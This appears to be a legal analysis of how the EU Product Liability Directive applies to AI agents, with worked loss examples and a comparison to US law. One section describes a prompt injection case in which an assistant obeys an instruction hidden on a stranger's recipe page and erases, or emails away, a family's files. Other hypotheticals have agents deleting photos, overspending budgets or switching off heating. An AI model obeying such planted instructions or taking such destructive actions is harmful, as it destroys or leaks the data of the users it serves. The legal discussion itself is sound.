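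The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The text originally said after 9 December. Products released on 9 December would have fallen under neither directive, because the 1985 directive continues to govern only those released before that date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. An agent released before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules. If a later update substantially modifies it, the directive treats it as newly supplied on the day of the update, so the new rules probably apply from then on.

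### Software as a product, and who made it

Software is a product under the directive whether people install it or use it over the internet, so the hiring agent is a product even if the vendor runs it on its own servers. Information is not a product. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The vendor of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice may rely on this ruling. It would help the vendor of an agent much less, because when an agent deletes a file, the harm comes from running the software, not from someone reading its output.

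The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it developed, or puts its own name on it. A company that develops an agent for its own use can also be a manufacturer. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable too, and the victim can claim the full sum from either. The developer of the model inside an agent can therefore be liable, unless it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the vendor's instructions.

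If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The further fallback for physical goods, suing the firm that stores and ships them, does not apply to downloaded agents. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an app store only if an average consumer would believe that the store itself, or a trader under its control, supplied the agent.

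### Where autonomy enters: the expected level of safety

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and its ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release.

Autonomy matters under that last factor. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. The result is similar to California's bar on blaming the AI, but it comes from the definition of a defect. The factor's wording also avoids much of the dispute over whether an agent that saves notes to a file is "learning", because a new tool is a new feature even if the model never changes.

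Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as what a machine operator does when concentration lapses. This matters for agents that ask permission, because vendors know that people approve nearly every request and catch fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on. A vendor that relies only on tired users' approval to prevent a disastrous command will struggle to blame them for the resulting harm. Warnings do not help much either, because under the directive a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

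An agent can make a mistake without being defective. Courts would do better to look at its safeguards than at its error rate. If an agent files 10,000 documents correctly and deletes one that mattered, its vendor will argue that nobody expects perfection. But if the agent could have moved deleted files to a recycle bin for 30 days and instead erased them at once, the public was entitled to expect the bin. If the vendor added one later, that would not in itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

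### Control after the sale

Traditionally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The directive keeps this defence, except where the defect is caused by software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so most vendors of agents will have it while they stay in business.

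If a vendor sells an assistant in January, replaces its model in March, and the assistant causes damage in April, the vendor cannot defend itself by arguing that the January version was safe. The vendor is also responsible for components it supplies or authorises, but it does not consent to a component merely by making a connection technically possible or failing to forbid it. If the user connects a calendar tool from an unrelated firm through an open interface, and that tool is the faulty part, the claim is against the tool's maker.

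Users can change an agent too, most easily by widening its permissions. Somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial only if it:

- changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee; and
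- creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk.

Turning on a setting that the vendor built will rarely meet the first condition, because the vendor must have foreseen that people would use it. The vendor therefore stays liable for what its "allow everything" mode does, although a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Private users are also unlikely to become manufacturers, because putting a product into service requires a commercial activity. A company that rewrites an office agent to control warehouse machinery is much more likely to become one.

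### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which may mean compiling new documents. For an agent, the useful evidence would be the log of tool calls, the standing instructions and the update history.

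The court presumes a product is defective if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where the law requires logging, missing logs can count as breaking such a rule. The AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems from December 2027, but not for ordinary personal assistants, even though their owners may need the logs just as much.

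If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but they still do much to solve the problem of several companies and no clear culprit, at least for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

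A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so being surprised by its agent's behaviour is not a defence. Terms of service cannot exclude liability to the victim, and national law cannot cap it. Victims have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product's release.

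### Which countries have passed the rules

The directive requires each member state to change its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

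Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag passed its law in October, and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will probably be late. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A victim in a country that has missed the deadline to put the directive into national law generally cannot rely on it against a private company, because a directive binds states. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for its delay.

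National laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to prevent that. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, as the directive permits. Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test for "excessive difficulties", which the directive does not expressly permit.

### Three losses, with sums

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage:

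- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work.

Liability covers all material losses that result from such damage. Pure economic loss (financial loss without such damage), discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability.

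| What the agent does | Loss | Due under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photos | €900 to recover them | €900 |
| Orders €4,000 of adverts on a €2,000 budget | €2,000 | Nothing |
| Wrongly rejects an applicant | €10,000 in lost wages | Nothing |

In the first case, the owner of a personal assistant tells it to free up storage, and it permanently erases 12,000 pictures. A recovery firm restores 9,000 of them for 900 euros. If a court finds the assistant defective, its manufacturer owes the full 900 euros. The 1985 directive would have deducted 500 euros from a property damage claim, but Januschewsky notes that this deduction is now disappearing. The other 3,000 pictures have no market price, so national rules on non-material loss determine whether the owner receives anything for them.

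The family could not recover the 900 euros if it had a free backup, because it would have no material loss. If 4,000 of the pictures were of cakes for the owner's bakery website, they would be work data, and excluding their share of the bill would leave 600 euros. The directive is stricter about data than about objects, since it covers a laptop that the owner uses both at home and in the bakery but not a photo used for both.

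The claim over the advert budget fails both because the claimant is a company and because the loss is purely financial. A private person whose assistant overspent by 2,000 euros on a holiday could not recover the money under product liability law either. If the same assistant turned off the heating in January, and a frozen pipe burst and did 2,000 euros of damage to the floor, the manufacturer would owe the full amount if the assistant was defective. The assistant acts with the same independence in both cases, and only the kind of loss differs. To recover the overspending, the owner has to rely on the contract with the vendor.

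The applicant spends four months without a job that would have paid 2,500 euros a month, so she loses 10,000 euros. The directive does not cover pure economic loss or discrimination, so she could not claim this money under it even if the agent rejected her because of her sex. A doctor might certify that the rejection caused a depressive illness, which would be a personal injury. She would still have to show that the agent lacked the safety the public may expect, and few people expect recruitment software to protect applicants from the effects of rejection. Her best routes remain discrimination law and the GDPR, which the directive does not affect.

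This limit matters to the debate in Brussels over reviving the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October debate, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. One Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. The comparison makes her case look weaker than it is, because product liability will now cover an agent that starts a fire. Victims who lose wages or suffer discrimination still have to prove fault or find another law.

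### Instructions hidden on someone else's page

Suppose the assistant reads a recipe page where a stranger has hidden an instruction to erase the user's files, and it obeys. If the product was also defective, the stranger's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive gives the exploitation of a security weakness as an example of such an act. The dispute would therefore be over whether obeying the hidden text shows a defect.

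The manufacturer might argue that no vendor can fully prevent this kind of attack. The defence described above does not cover that argument, because it concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and this weakness is well known. The argument is still relevant to what the public may expect. A fair answer is that people cannot expect an agent to recognise every trick, but they can expect that an agent that reads strangers' pages will not be able to erase everything without a check. EU cybersecurity rules will set part of this standard. Reporting duties under one of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, began on 11 September, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

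If the hidden text made the assistant email the photos to the stranger instead of erasing them, the directive would not apply, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data. The family would have to rely on data protection law.

### Open-source components

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds such software into an agent it sells, the vendor, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it. A family that installs a hobbyist's free agent directly may therefore have nobody to sue under the directive and have to bear the 900-euro loss.

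It is less clear whether the exemption for free and open-source software covers companies that publish AI models for free download. The directive treats supply as commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It does not specify whether supply is also commercial when a company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services. Product liability generally covers free goods supplied for a business purpose, which is a good reason to treat such supply as commercial. Some of these models also come with restrictions on use, which may disqualify them because the exemption requires a licence that lets anyone run, change and share the software freely.

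### The American position

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and many courts start from the idea that a product is a tangible thing. The car in *Benavides v. Tesla* clearly was a product, but it is less certain that software alone is. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over an algorithm that scored defendants for pretrial release, alleging that a man released before trial had killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey's statute. A vendor whose agent only scores job applicants could make the same argument.

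The best-known ruling the other way came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas or expressions within it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction. Other families have brought similar claims, including Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over his death.

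The distinction in *Garcia* helps people harmed by agents. Erasing a drive or switching off the heating expresses no idea, so a court that accepts a chatbot's design as a product should find it easier to accept claims over an agent's actions. American law tends to bar claims for purely financial loss, so the claim over the adverts would fail there too. It generally gives business property more protection than the directive does. If a defective agent steered a forklift into a company's stock, the company might have a product claim in many states but would have none under the EU rules.

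Two bills would move American law further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Businesses that use a system would be liable as developers if they substantially modified it, much as in the EU. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed to make developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model does something that would be a tort if a human did it. Claimants would not have to prove a defect, so the bill would cover an agent that files 10,000 documents correctly but carelessly erases a stranger's document.
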